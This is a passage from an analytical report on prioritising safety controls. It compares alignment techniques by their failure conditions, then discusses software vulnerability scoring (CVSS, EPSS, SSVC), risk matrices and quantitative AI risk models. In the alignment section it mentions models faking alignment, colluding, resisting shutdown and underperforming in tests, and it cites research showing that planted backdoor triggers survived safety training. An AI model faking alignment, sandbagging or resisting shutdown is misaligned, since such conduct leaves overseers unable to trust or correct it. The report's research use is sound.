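- Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
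- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training on something like insecure code makes a model misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models draw dangerous lessons from their alignment training when they meet new situations.

Their summary table gives these counts:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it |
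|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
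| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, then trains a better AI on the results | 2 |

When techniques are combined, the failure conditions they share matter more than each technique's total. RLHF is standard in current models, and all five conditions that may defeat it may also defeat AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization, so adding either or both leaves all five uncovered. Adding debate leaves four, and adding representation engineering instead leaves two. Debate has a poor total, but it is one of the few techniques that Dung and Mai expect to withstand a model that pretends to be aligned. Such a model is one of the two weaknesses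 of representation engineering, so combining it with debate leaves only the danger that models generalize badly from alignment training. Of the seven techniques, only Scientist AI avoids that danger.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest over one that fails less often but in the same conditions. This matches the result for the human review and the third filter. A priority label for an alignment technique would therefore have to change whenever developers adopted another technique.

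The counts are rough. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory and theoretical, and their table doesn't always match their text. The table lists iterated amplification as prone to neither deception nor collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both, which would double its total from two to four. Techniques that share a condition each have a meaningful chance of failing under it, but one might still hold when another fails. The counts also treat all seven conditions as equally likely and equally serious, which they surely aren't.

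Some experimental evidence supports the concern. Dung and Mai cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who gave language models a hidden trigger that made them misbehave. Three standard kinds of safety training, including RLHF, could fail to remove the trigger even when combined. Because the researchers planted it deliberately, the experiment shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often it would arise by itself.

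Some of the techniques that fail differently may also be hard to combine. RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering fit the usual way of building a model, in which the model learns most of its abilities before alignment training begins. Debate and iterated amplification are meant for training in which a model learns its abilities and its alignment together. Scientist AI needs a new kind of system that would probably be less capable for the foreseeable future. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some alternatives in reserve, so that developers could switch if, for example, models began to resist being shut down. A list ranked by present benefit would put these reserve techniques last, because they reduce no risk today.

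## What software vulnerability ratings show about misdirected effort

Software security is one of the few fields that both rate risks in advance and record which ones later come true. For about two decades, security teams have used severity ratings to decide which flaws to fix first, and security companies have recorded which flaws attackers went on to use. Most other fields that rate risks lack such records, so estimates of the effort that ratings waste usually come from simulations.

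### How CVSS scores a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit. Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities get an identifier called a CVE number, and NIST lists them in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The usual rating is a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams.

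*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) describes the eight questions behind the main CVSS score, called the base score. Four are about how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, whether the attack needs special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a user has to do something. One is whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. The other three are about how much confidentiality, integrity and availability would suffer.

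Version 3.1 of CVSS turns each answer into a number. If the damage can't spread, the formula is:

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The base score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. AV, the attack vector, is 0.85 if someone can attack over a network and 0.55 if the attack must be local. AC, PR and UI stand for the other three questions about difficulty, and C, I and A stand for the three kinds of damage.

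A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a machine, with no account and no help from a user, has an exploitability of 3.9 and an impact of 5.9, for a score of 9.8. If the attack has to be local, the score is 8.4. Scores up to 3.9 count as Low, 4.0–6.9 as Medium, 7.0–8.9 as High and 9.0 or more as Critical, so that one difference moves the flaw from Critical to High.

None of the eight questions is about whether anyone is likely to attack or what the affected machine is for. FIRST says that CVSS measures severity and that people should not use it to measure risk, but many do. Wunder and colleagues cite a 2018 critique in which Spring and others objected that companies use the base score directly as a risk rating and that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification.

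### High scores and real attacks

Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, tested how well the score matched real attacks by comparing the 49,599 flaws then in the NVD with 1,277 that the security company Symantec had detected in attacks. They called scores of 9 or more High, scores below 6 Low and the rest Medium, which differs from today's bands. The last column is calculated from their counts.

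| Score | Flaws in the NVD | Flaws Symantec saw attacked | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| Medium | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Low | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |

A team that fixed only the flaws rated High would have missed 52% of the flaws that were attacked, and more than 90% of its fixes would have gone to flaws with no recorded attack.

Raw counts can mislead. Symantec, for example, would rarely see attacks on software its customers don't use. Allodi and Massacci therefore used the case-control design that doctors had used to link smoking with lung cancer. They treated the attacked flaws as the cases and drew 400 random samples of flaws that could do similar kinds of damage. They did the same with two narrower lists: flaws for which someone had published code proving that an attack works, and flaws in exploit kits, the ready-made attack tools that criminals sell.

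| List | Attacked, if scored Medium or High | Attacked, if scored Low |
|---|---|---|
| NVD | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Public proof-of-concept code | 11.8% | 1.3% |
| Exploit kits | 81.7% | 20.0% |

A team would have learned far more about a flaw from its presence in an exploit kit than from its score. Allodi and Massacci interpreted the gap of about 3.5 percentage points in the NVD row as the risk reduction from patching by score alone, and compared it with the 43% reduction from wearing a seat belt.

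That comparison is too hard on CVSS. Only about 4% of the flaws in the matched NVD sample had been attacked, so even a test that classified 90% of attacked flaws and 90% of the others correctly would produce a gap of only about 28 points. According to the journal version of the study, published in 2014, fixing a flaw just because its score is high is equivalent to picking flaws at random. The 2013 counts don't support quite so strong a conclusion, since flaws rated high made up 14% of the database but 48% of the attacked flaws, more than three times what random picking would give.

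The score was much worse at ruling flaws out. In the matched sample, about three-quarters of the flaws with no recorded attack still scored Medium or High, so a team that followed the scores would have found few flaws it could safely skip.

Fixing only flaws in the top band (9.0 or higher) misses most of those that attackers are known to have exploited. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public catalogue of known exploited flaws, and 64% of the 1,812 in it score below 9.0, according to 0dayNews' *Vulnerability Guides*.

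### When assessors score the same flaw

In the winter of 2020–21, Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four flaws each. One was a flaw in the Chrome browser that attackers could exploit by luring someone to a malicious web page. About 70% of assessors gave the official answer, that the attack came over a network, and 30% said it was local. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat triggered by a malformed PDF, about 60% gave the official answer, local, and 40% said network. Changing only that answer from local to network raises either flaw's score from 7.8 to 8.8.

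Assessors also disagreed about whether cross-site scripting requires a user to do something. In this attack, an attacker gets malicious code to run in a web page that other people visit. A typical flaw of this kind scores 6.1 if user action is needed and 7.2 if it isn't, so a rule to fix everything scoring 7 or higher would cover the flaw only if the assessor decided that no user action was needed.

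Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed the severity rating of at least one, although nothing about the flaws had changed. This is less alarming than it sounds, because each participant scored four flaws, and 68% is what we would expect if about a quarter of individual ratings changed independently of one another.

The study probably overstates everyday disagreement, because the researchers picked flaws and questions that experienced assessors had found troublesome. The participants also worked alone, whereas at work about ten people usually contribute to a score. But in an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, where most of the flaws were chosen at random, 38% of ratings still fell in a different severity band from the NVD's.

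Better training might not help much. Wunder and colleagues found that errors had more to do with the questions themselves than with an assessor's experience or knowledge of the documentation, which 30% of assessors had never read. Of the assessors, 85% called CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful.

### Predicting attacks with EPSS

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a software flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST publishes the scores and updates them daily. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists some of the inputs to the EPSS machine-learning model: the vendor, the flaw's age, its CVSS metric values, online mentions and any public exploit code. EPSS reports each score as a number between 0 and 1, without a High or Low label.

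Teams can compare patching rules on three measures. Effort is the number of flaws a rule selects for fixing, coverage is the share of exploited flaws it selects, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that are exploited. In the data behind the original model, which *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) describes, attackers had exploited 276 of 6,550 flaws. A rule to fix everything with a CVSS score of 9 or more had an effort of 813 flaws (12% of the total), 69 of them exploited, so its coverage was 25% and its efficiency 8.5%.

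Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* is the latest published comparison, using version 4 of EPSS, from 2025, and about 239,000 flaws. It compares a common rule, fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more, with an EPSS cut-off that has roughly the same coverage. The row for random choice is calculated from the other figures.

| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.7% | 50.7% | about 4% |
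| CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| EPSS cut-off | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

The CVSS rule protects against most attacks, but mainly because it selects half of all known flaws. That is about 121,000 fixes, compared with about 14,000 under the EPSS rule.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), which describes version 3 of EPSS, compares the coverage of two rules that take the same effort. A rule to fix flaws with a CVSS score of 9.1 or more caught 33.5% of exploited flaws, while an EPSS rule that selected the same number of flaws caught 90.4%. This is probably the closest any field comes to directly measuring how much labels misdirect effort.

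Coverage doesn't measure lost risk reduction, because it counts every exploited flaw equally, however much damage the attack did. EPSS doesn't estimate damage either, or account for the protections a particular organization already has. Suppose one flaw has a 50% chance of being exploited and would cost a company $100,000 if it were, while another has a 2% chance but would expose the company's model weights and cost $20 million. EPSS would rank the first flaw far higher, but its expected loss is $50,000, against $400,000 for the second. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) notes that defenders often combine CVSS for severity with EPSS for likelihood and add other data.

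The effort measure has a similar weakness because it counts every fix as one unit of work. Some patches install automatically overnight, while others require a hospital or factory to shut down a system. A single update can also fix dozens of flaws.

The comparison also comes from a company with a stake in the result, since Empirical Security builds EPSS and sells services around it. Outsiders can't rerun the model because its data and code aren't public. A member of the EPSS interest group calls the process opaque and warns that the donated data could stop at any time, in a critique hosted by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws. But the scores are public, so anyone with a separate record of attacks can check them, and a gap of eight to one leaves a lot of room for error.

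### More flaws and faster attacks

Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced that version 5 would be released on 15 June 2026. Version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, where a perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. The announcement includes no new figures for effort or coverage.

EPSS looks only at the next 30 days, so a low score doesn't rule out earlier attacks. In May 2025, Peter Mell of NIST and Jonathan Spring of CISA proposed a way to estimate past exploitation from a flaw's old EPSS scores, which they called LEV, for "likely exploited vulnerabilities". If p₁ to pₙ are the scores at the start of successive 30-day periods, the probability that someone has exploited the flaw by the end is at least about:

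1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A flaw with an EPSS score of 5% in each of 12 periods would have a combined probability of 46%. The formula treats the periods as independent, and any errors in EPSS carry over into its results. Mell and Spring said they needed industry's help to measure how well it performs.

NIST can no longer keep up with reported software flaws. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff used to add details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to every entry. Since 15 April 2026, they have done so only for entries that meet certain criteria, and they label the rest "Lowest Priority". NIST has also stopped routinely giving its own severity score when the organization that submitted the flaw has supplied one. Many flaws will therefore get no second score, even though assessors often disagree.

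NIST introduced the "Lowest Priority" label in the same month that it proposed dropping priority labels from its AI profile. But the label only describes a flaw's place in NIST's own queue. NIST concedes that flaws with this label may still have a significant impact on the systems they affect, and anyone can email to ask for a flaw to be moved up. In August, NIST asked the public how to modernize the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Poireault (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*, reports that NIST listed "static prioritization" among the methods that are becoming inadequate.

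AI is adding to the number of disclosed flaws, since models can find flaws in source code that human reviewers overlook. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been disclosed in 2026 by mid-November. If the shares in the version 4 comparison hold for these flaws, a rule to fix everything scored 7 or more would select about 51,000 of them, and the EPSS cut-off would select about 6,000. No organization runs all the affected software, but a rule that selects half of all flaws becomes harder to follow each year as disclosures increase.

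AI is also increasing the speed and scale of malicious activity, and attackers have begun to use AI agents for several stages of an attack, according to *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. CrowdSec's *How to Prioritise CVEs by Real Exploitation, Beyond CVSS* (2026) reports that a new CISA directive gives federal agencies 72 hours to fix the highest-risk exploited flaws on publicly exposed systems. A CVSS base score can't reflect any of this because it is designed to stay the same over time, even after someone publishes a working attack.

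Cheaper attacks could also weaken EPSS, which is trained on past attacks. Allodi and Massacci found that attackers put extra work into a flaw mainly when the reward was large. About 84% of attacked medium-complexity flaws had a high impact, compared with about 25% of all medium-complexity flaws in the NVD. If an AI agent can do the extra work for a few dollars, flaws that attackers used to ignore may become worth exploiting. Version 3 of EPSS lost only a little accuracy in two years, but that was before the most capable hacking models came out.

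### What CVSS's authors intended

In fairness to FIRST, it never meant the base score to be used alone. CVSS has one optional score that adjusts for changes over time, such as the appearance of a working attack, and another that adjusts for the user's own systems. FIRST also tells users to consider other factors, such as financial losses and the threat of injury. The current version, 4.0, released in 2023, labels the base score CVSS-B when it is used without the other two, so that readers can see what it leaves out.

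CVSS's designers are therefore not to blame for much of this, but prioritizing by base score alone is still a mistake. Base scores are free and already filled in, while each organization has to work out the adjustments itself. Official guidance also encouraged organizations to rely on base scores. Allodi and Massacci quote a NIST protocol that told organizations to use them to help decide which flaws to fix first, and US government purchasing rules required products to support that protocol. NIST's draft AI profile has the same weakness, because its labels are also supplied ready-made and adjusting them is left to each organization.

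### What attack records miss

Defenders of severity ratings can also point out that nobody sees every attack. Symantec's record came from general antivirus products, and Allodi and Massacci warned that their conclusions don't extend to attacks aimed at a particular organization. EPSS can also miss targeted attacks. *Day 9｜EPSS*, by the developer 蔡小靚 (2026), reports an EPSS score of only 1.7% for a flaw in Juniper network equipment that is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. The attack needs local access, and spies or criminals had used it against only a few targets, so sensors that monitor for mass attacks would rarely detect it.

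The same gaps affect the coverage figures. Empirical Security both trains and tests EPSS on attacks that sensors detected, so an undetected attack doesn't count as a miss. This may not matter much for a company that mostly faces mass attacks. An AI company that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its model weights has much less reason to trust the figures.

Attack records also partly reflect how defenders behave. If most organizations quickly fix flaws that CVSS rates Critical, attackers gain less from those flaws and may turn to others. Some Critical flaws may therefore have no recorded attack because the rating led organizations to fix them quickly, rather than because the rating was a false alarm. The number of such flaws can't be determined from attack records alone, but they probably don't explain most of the 94% of fixes that miss under the CVSS rule, since many organizations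 take months to patch.

### How far this applies to AI controls

AI systems run on ordinary software, so the findings apply directly to flaws in that software. NIST's draft labels finding vulnerabilities as High priority in all three Focus Areas. A team that follows this advice will find thousands of them, and it would waste much of its effort if it fixed them in order of CVSS score.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable record of outcomes for other AI controls. EPSS draws on exploitation of around 12,000 flaws a month, so its builders find out within weeks whether a prediction was right. But when an AI safeguard works, often nothing visible happens, and the harms that worry people most have never occurred.

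The eightfold saving in effort probably doesn't apply to NIST's draft either. It was possible because attackers exploit only about 4% of known flaws in a given month and leave clues about which ones they will choose. Most of the draft's 106 outcomes presumably reduce risk at least a little for most organizations, so a team couldn't justify skipping nearly all of them, even with a perfect ranking.

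Consistency is easier to study because it doesn't require a record of harm. NIST, or anyone else who labels controls, could ask a panel to label the same 20 controls twice, nine months apart, and publish how many labels changed. CVSS assessors had eight defined questions and official worked examples, and they still disagreed. A panel deciding whether a control is "most critical" has less guidance, but it might agree more often because it has only three labels to choose from.

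A few AI controls could also have outcome records fairly soon. Developers see many attempts to get past their misuse filters, and could record which kinds succeed and which fixes stop them. These records would omit attempts that neither the filter nor anyone else recognized as misuse.

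## When labels are good enough and what can replace them

Most of the CVSS users whom Wunder and colleagues questioned called the system inconsistent, but most also found it useful. Both views can be right, because an unreliable label can still be better than any alternative a busy team has time to use.

### Speed, cost and false precision

Labels save readers time. The UK Ministry of Defence says risk matrices have the advantage of quickly showing managers the most significant issues without swamping them with detail. According to Vatanpour and colleagues, Britain's National Health Service wanted a tool that staff in different professions could use with consistent results for clinical, financial and reputational risks. Estimating expected losses for all of these would take several kinds of specialist.

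Analysis also costs money, which matters most to small organizations. Suppose a team with $50,000 could remove $200,000 of expected loss with the best plan, or $150,000 by following labels. If finding the best plan costs $15,000, the team has only $35,000 left for controls. At the same rate of return, that would remove $140,000, so the team should follow the labels. A team with a hundred times the budget would spend only 0.3% of it on the same analysis and would remove much more loss than by following labels.

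Another defence of labels is that numbers look more certain than they are. Writing "$3 million a year" beside an AI control implies knowledge that nobody has, while everyone can see that "High" is rough. Wall notes that people often defend matrices as the only option when data are scarce, and replies that the ratings have all the usual weaknesses of subjective judgement. Scarce data therefore weaken the label as much as the number. The number at least gives critics something definite to dispute, as long as whoever passes it on includes its range.

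### Talbot's defence of matrices

Julian Talbot, who carries out security risk assessments and co-wrote a handbook on them, responds to Cox's criticisms in *What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017). Talbot argues mainly that most of the flaws appear only when people use a matrix alone, and that they rarely do. In this view, the risk manager is responsible for choosing the controls and uses the matrix to support that decision. Talbot would use a matrix alongside precise descriptions of each risk, clear category definitions, a ranking of types of control, and an estimate of costs and benefits.

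Precise descriptions probably help. "Compromise of sensitive information" could mean espionage by a competitor or a briefcase stolen from a car, and two assessors who picture different events will disagree about the rating. Talbot asks for the consequence, the asset, the source and the event in every description. A guide to AI controls could similarly state which harm a High label refers to.

Talbot also argues that any risk on the High list needs attention, so it hardly matters whether it comes third or fourth. That is true if the team can afford to address the whole list, but if the budget covers only the first three risks, the one ranked fourth gets no funding.

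*Yet another article about risk matrices* (Talbot, 2023) claims from experience that a register of several hundred risks usually shrinks to 30 to 50 once someone groups the related ones, and that treating the top ten well typically also deals with the next 20. If AI controls overlap that much, a coarse ranking would lose less than the knapsack examples suggest. But Talbot gives no data for either claim, and builds and sells software for making risk matrices.

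The 2023 article criticizes Thomas and colleagues for rating vague events, such as a blowout, instead of properly defined risks. But better definitions would not have prevented their most striking result, because the ranking changed when they reversed the numbering without changing the events. Talbot also points out that many successful organizations use matrices, but this is weak evidence that matrices help, since many unsuccessful ones presumably use them too.

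Talbot and the critics mostly agree about spending. In one of Talbot's examples, a leaking kitchen pipe rates Low, but calling a plumber costs so little that the organization should do it anyway. Talbot calls it folly to allocate resources from a matrix alone. Talbot's defence therefore supports using labels to start a discussion about spending, but not funding controls in label order.

### Conditions under which a matrix works

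Cox advised organizations to use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them, not to abandon them. Wolters Kluwer (2022) quotes his view that a matrix can be very useful when probability and consequence are positively correlated.

The two-by-two matrix that ranked risks backwards shows why. Suppose each risk's probability now equals its consequence, with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each risk then has either two low values or two high ones, so none is Medium and every High risk is larger than every Low one. The matrix puts half of all random pairs in the right order and ties the other half.

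The corresponding condition for controls is that those aimed at the largest risks also remove the largest share of them. A panel can check this roughly by plotting 20 controls by their ratings for risk size and share removed. If the points slope downwards, the panel should stop combining the ratings in a matrix. Vatanpour and colleagues similarly advise analysts who lack data to consider the likely direction of the correlation before trusting a matrix's colours. They would let a matrix inform decisions but not determine them.

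Better design can remove some of the faults of risk matrices. In 2015 the Danish safety researcher Nijs Jan Duijm published recommendations on how to scale the categories, how the colours should reflect an organization's definition of risk and its aversion to major accidents, and how to use a single matrix across a whole company. Duijm also proposed replacing the grid with a diagram that has continuous scales. A small change in an estimate then moves a risk a small distance, whereas on a grid it can move the risk into another category. The diagram still doesn't show what it would cost to reduce the risk.

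### Weights from ranks

Decision analysts have better evidence that order alone can be enough, at least for setting weights. Suppose a panel is scoring controls on effect and speed, and can say only that the swing in effect matters more. The weight on effect then lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1. The rank order centroid method takes the middle of that range, which gives 0.75 for effect and 0.25 for speed. With n criteria, the weight of the one ranked i-th is:

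wᵢ = (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n) / n

Barron and Barrett tested this method and two others in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996). All three were "surprisingly efficacious" at finding the best option, and the centroid weights were the most accurate. In a simulation of this kind, a computer generates "true" weights, keeps only their order, converts that order back into weights, and checks whether both sets of weights lead to the same option.

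The simplest case, with two options and two criteria, can be worked out by hand. Suppose scores are evenly spread between 0 and 100, and the larger true weight is evenly spread between 0.5 and 1. Choosing with centroid weights then gives the better option about 94% of the time, and choosing with equal weights about 86%. These rates are high partly because one option beats the other on both criteria in half of all cases, where any positive weights give the right answer. Most mistakes happen when the two options are nearly equal, so the chosen option is only slightly worse.

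These figures flatter the centroid method, because 0.75 is exactly the centre of the range that the true weights came from. *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights* points out that nobody knows the real weights in an actual decision, or even whether they exist. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* therefore used a large sample of weights that analysts had obtained from people making real decisions. A method called sum reciprocal came closest on average. A simpler rule, which makes each weight 0.716 times the one before, did as well on three of the four measures. For five criteria, that rule spreads the weight more evenly than the centroid method does:

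| Rank of criterion | Centroid weight | Weight with a fixed ratio of 0.716 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 35% |
| 2 | 26% | 25% |
| 3 | 16% | 18% |
| 4 | 9% | 13% |
| 5 | 4% | 9% |

However, ranks have no clear advantage over rough numbers. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* compared weights from ranks with weights from people's estimates of ratios, after adding random errors to both. The ratio weights did better when the errors were small or moderate, and the two did about equally well when the errors were large. The errors were unbiased, so the result doesn't cover a panel whose members all err in the same direction.

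### Equal weights

An even cruder method gives every factor the same weight. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, its best-known advocate, predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Harford recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions* (2026) that 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares three ways of predicting an outcome from the same information: human judgement, a sum with equal weights, and a formula with weights fitted to past cases and tested on new ones. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect.

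| What they predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of graduate students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in every example, and better than the fitted weights in both student examples. Those two samples were small (about 100 students each), so the fitted weights partly reflected chance patterns. With 861 patients, the fitted weights did better than equal weights. Equal weights don't depend on a sample, and most of the useful knowledge is already in choosing the factors and knowing whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

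This is an argument for simple scoring of AI controls, where data are even scarcer. A panel that scores each control from 0 to 100 on a few sensible factors and adds up the scores may well do better than one that debates each control as a whole and votes on a label. Nobody has tested this, because a test would require a record of how much harm each control prevented.

### Why those results don't settle budgets

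The work on rank-based weights assumes that the analyst ranks the criteria and has proper scores for every option on each of them. A priority label ranks the options themselves and leaves out the scores, so evidence that ranking criteria loses little doesn't show that ranking options also loses little.

In most of those tests, the task is also to pick the single best option, while a team with a budget needs the best set. Treating cost as one more criterion doesn't solve this, because it adds points for low cost instead of dividing benefit by cost. In the four-control knapsack example, suppose a panel ranks benefit above low cost and uses centroid weights, which is a reasonable choice. A then scores 75, B 54, C 45 and D 25. This is the same order as the labels, so the team would again buy A.

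Dawes's examples also avoid the other two difficulties. Grades have a maximum, so no single student can account for most of the total, whereas one catastrophe can account for most of an expected loss. A correlation of 0.60 across ordinary cases is little evidence that a formula would identify the extreme one. One student's grades also hardly depend on who else the university admits, but monitoring is useless without logs. A simple sum would need a separate rule for each of these problems.

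### Quantitative risk models

Krisper would replace ordinal ratings altogether, with ranges of values and probability distributions. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, published one of the first detailed attempts to do this for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats the yearly harm from one type of attack as a product:

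expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete several steps. Suppose 50 groups each make 10 attempts a year, each success does $1 million of damage, and an attack has three steps with chances of 40%, 25% and 20%. Multiplying the steps gives a 2% chance of success, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. A control that halves the chance of the first step removes $5 million of that harm. Adding a control that halves the second step removes only $2.5 million more, though either control would have removed $5 million by itself. The model includes this interaction because it multiplies the steps, but a pair of labels can't represent it.

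To build such a model, the researchers choose a scenario and break it into factors. They use past incidents to estimate each factor for a world without AI, then choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) to represent what an AI system can do. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and multiplies them, producing a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure.

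All this takes a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, ransomware against small companies, each expert had to give up to 50 estimates twice, with reasons. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers relied on a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different security experts, with one human checking for implausible answers.

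The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the method multiplies the factors, the two groups' figures for the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Even so, the numbers showed that the groups disagreed mainly about quantities. If they had used labels, both might have written "High", and nobody would have learned this.

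In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, large-company ransomware and state espionage. This was partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly because it gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. The second reason reflects a fault in the method rather than anything about espionage.

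The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think they can help rank risks. The ranking could still be wrong if the language model underestimates some scenarios more than others. The risk models also leave out how defenders would respond and whether an AI developer's safeguards would keep attackers from accessing the AI. Because the models estimate the size of each risk, a team still has to estimate how much each control would change the factors.

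Extreme losses are another weak point, since the experts gave ranges for the average harm and not for the worst cases. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately. They also note that if AI systems perform below their true ability in tests, every risk model that relies on those tests will underestimate the risk.

They ran one encouraging check on the estimates for a world without AI. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model and sent it to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. One reviewer is a tiny sample, but any panel that assigns priority labels could run the same test with little effort by swapping a few labels before review.

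Teams that can't build a full model could attach numbers to the labels. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) for a ten-level matrix, with harm bands that span orders of magnitude and defined odds for likelihood. A team can compare "Removes $1 million to $10 million a year" with the price of a control, which it can't do with "Moderate", even though the range is hardly more precise.

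### The SSVC decision tree

Software security has developed an alternative that needs no probabilities. In 2019 Jonathan Spring, one of the critics of CVSS, and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree to sort software flaws. CISA has a version with four questions:

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
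| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | No; working attack code is public; yes |
| Can attackers automate the attack? | No; yes |
| How much control would they gain? | Partial; total |
| How badly would the organization's mission and the public suffer? | Low; medium; high |

Each of the 36 combinations leads to one of four decisions. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" means also watching it for changes. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than usual and involving supervisors, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible and involving senior leaders.

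These are still ordered labels, but they avoid some faults of a CVSS score. Nobody multiplies ordinal ratings. The first answer changes when attacks begin, and the last one depends on the organization, so two companies can reach different decisions about the same flaw. Each label also corresponds to an action the team should take. People who disagree about the decision can find the question they answered differently.

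The tree also has weaknesses. Its questions don't cover cost, and assessors can disagree about the answers, as they do with CVSS. Experts relied on judgement to choose the decision for each combination of answers. Flaws with the same decision are tied, so a team with 200 flaws marked "Act" and time for only 50 needs another way to choose.

A team could sort AI controls with a decision tree that branches on whether today's models can already cause the harm, whether the control's prerequisites are in place, and whether the control would stop anything that existing controls miss. The outcomes might be "build now", "build the prerequisite first", "prepare and wait" and "skip". The tree would separate urgency from value and catch the worst mistakes about dependencies, and it would take a few minutes per control. The team would still have to compare costs within the "build now" group.

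### Reasons without ranks

A guide can also explain why each control matters and leave the ranking to readers, as NIST would prefer for its AI profile. Readers would combine those reasons with what they know about their own systems, costs and existing controls.

The drawback is that every reader has to judge the outcomes themselves. At 15 minutes each, 106 outcomes take more than 26 hours, or over 26,000 hours across a thousand organizations. Some readers won't do it, and may instead start at the top of the list and work down. The page order then becomes an accidental ranking, probably a worse one than the experts would have chosen.

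A guide could reduce that work by publishing the facts that vary least between readers, such as a control's prerequisites, the harms it addresses and a typical range of costs. Readers would then need to work out only their own exposure and what they already have in place. The guide could also suggest an order of controls for one clearly described kind of organization, which others could adapt.

### How rough the numbers can be

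Estimates of what AI controls achieve often only have to be accurate enough to identify the better plan. In the four-control example, A would have to remove 75% more than its estimated 40 units to match the 70 units that B, C and D remove together.

That margin assumes that the other estimates are right. If A's benefit is too low and the others are too high by the same percentage, the two plans are level when the error reaches about 27%. Errors that affect every control equally don't matter at all. If the team has overestimated the number of attacks by a factor of ten, all four benefits shrink by that factor and the best plan stays the same. (The team might then find that none of the controls is worth its cost, which is a separate question.)

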